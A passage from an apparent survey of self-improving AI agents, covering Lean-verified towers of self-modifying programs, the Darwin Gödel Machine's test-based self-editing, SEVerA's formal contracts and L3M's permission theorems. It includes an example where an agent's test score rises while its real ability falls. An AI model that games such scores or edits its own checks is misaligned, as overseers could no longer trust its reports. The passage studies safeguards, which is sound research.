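The obstacle matters when the gate can change too. In another version, *lean-grey*, each level has a policy for admitting changes, and the level above can replace that policy. Amin proved that the tower stays safe if every available policy is sound. The assumption is necessary, since in Amin's counterexample a policy that accepts everything admits a change that makes the basic operations return 0. A level can verify changes to the level below but not to itself. Amin has not yet formalized the expected theorem that no program in the tower can verify the assumption for itself.

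A third project, *climber*, applies the same method to logic. A language model proposes new axioms for a very simple theory, along with proofs in Lean that they are sound. In a prepared example, the enlarged theory proves the consistency of the original theory, which the original could not do. Lean stays fixed throughout, and it can prove the new axioms sound because it is far stronger than either theory. An agent trying to replace Lean with an equally strong system would face the same obstacle as before.

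### Tests in place of proof, and a partial return

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues avoids the obstacle by not requiring a proof. It starts with one coding agent built on a fixed language model and runs for 80 rounds, creating one new version in each. In each round, the system picks a parent, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies logs of its own test results, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins an archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

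Some of these weaker versions lead to improvements much later. A proof-gated agent would never replace itself with a version it expected to be worse, though it could explore such versions in a sandbox. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are fixed, much as the checker is in a proof-gated agent. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents also let the AI edit the modification procedure. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive a version's whole line of descendants is, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes. This measurement replaces the question of whether a successor will approve good successors.

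Tests can mislead a self-improving system even if nobody tries to cheat. Moser and colleagues give an example with 20 tasks. The first version of the agent solves all 20, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count but leaves the agent unable to solve another at all. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. A proof would not help if the target theorem defined utility as the same score.

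Some systems from 2026 use proof again for part of the task. In *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes agent programs, and the system uses a program only if it satisfies a formal contract. Each call to a model inside the program has its own contract. A wrapper rejects outputs that violate this contract and, if necessary, returns a fallback that the Dafny verifier has proved acceptable. The guarantee holds whatever the model produces, so further training cannot break it.

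Many programs that satisfy a contract are still useless, so SEVerA then tunes the models on data. In one test, agents had to add the annotations that Dafny needs to verify a program. SEVerA's agents succeeded on 97.0% of the programs, compared with 86.9% for the best rival. When handling customer requests for a simulated airline, SEVerA's agents never broke the formal policy but completed only 52.6% of the tasks.

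Amazon's L3M is a system for running agents that write new tools for themselves. Eisenach, George and colleagues (*L3M*, 2026) wrote it in Lean and proved properties of the code that runs, so a change that breaks one of these properties does not compile. One theorem states that when an agent creates another, the new agent's permissions do not exceed its parent's. Another states that a tool an agent writes uses only approved operations. The build process, rather than a theorem, prevents agents from forging permissions. The theorems limit what a new tool may do, but L3M relies on experience to determine whether the tool is any good.
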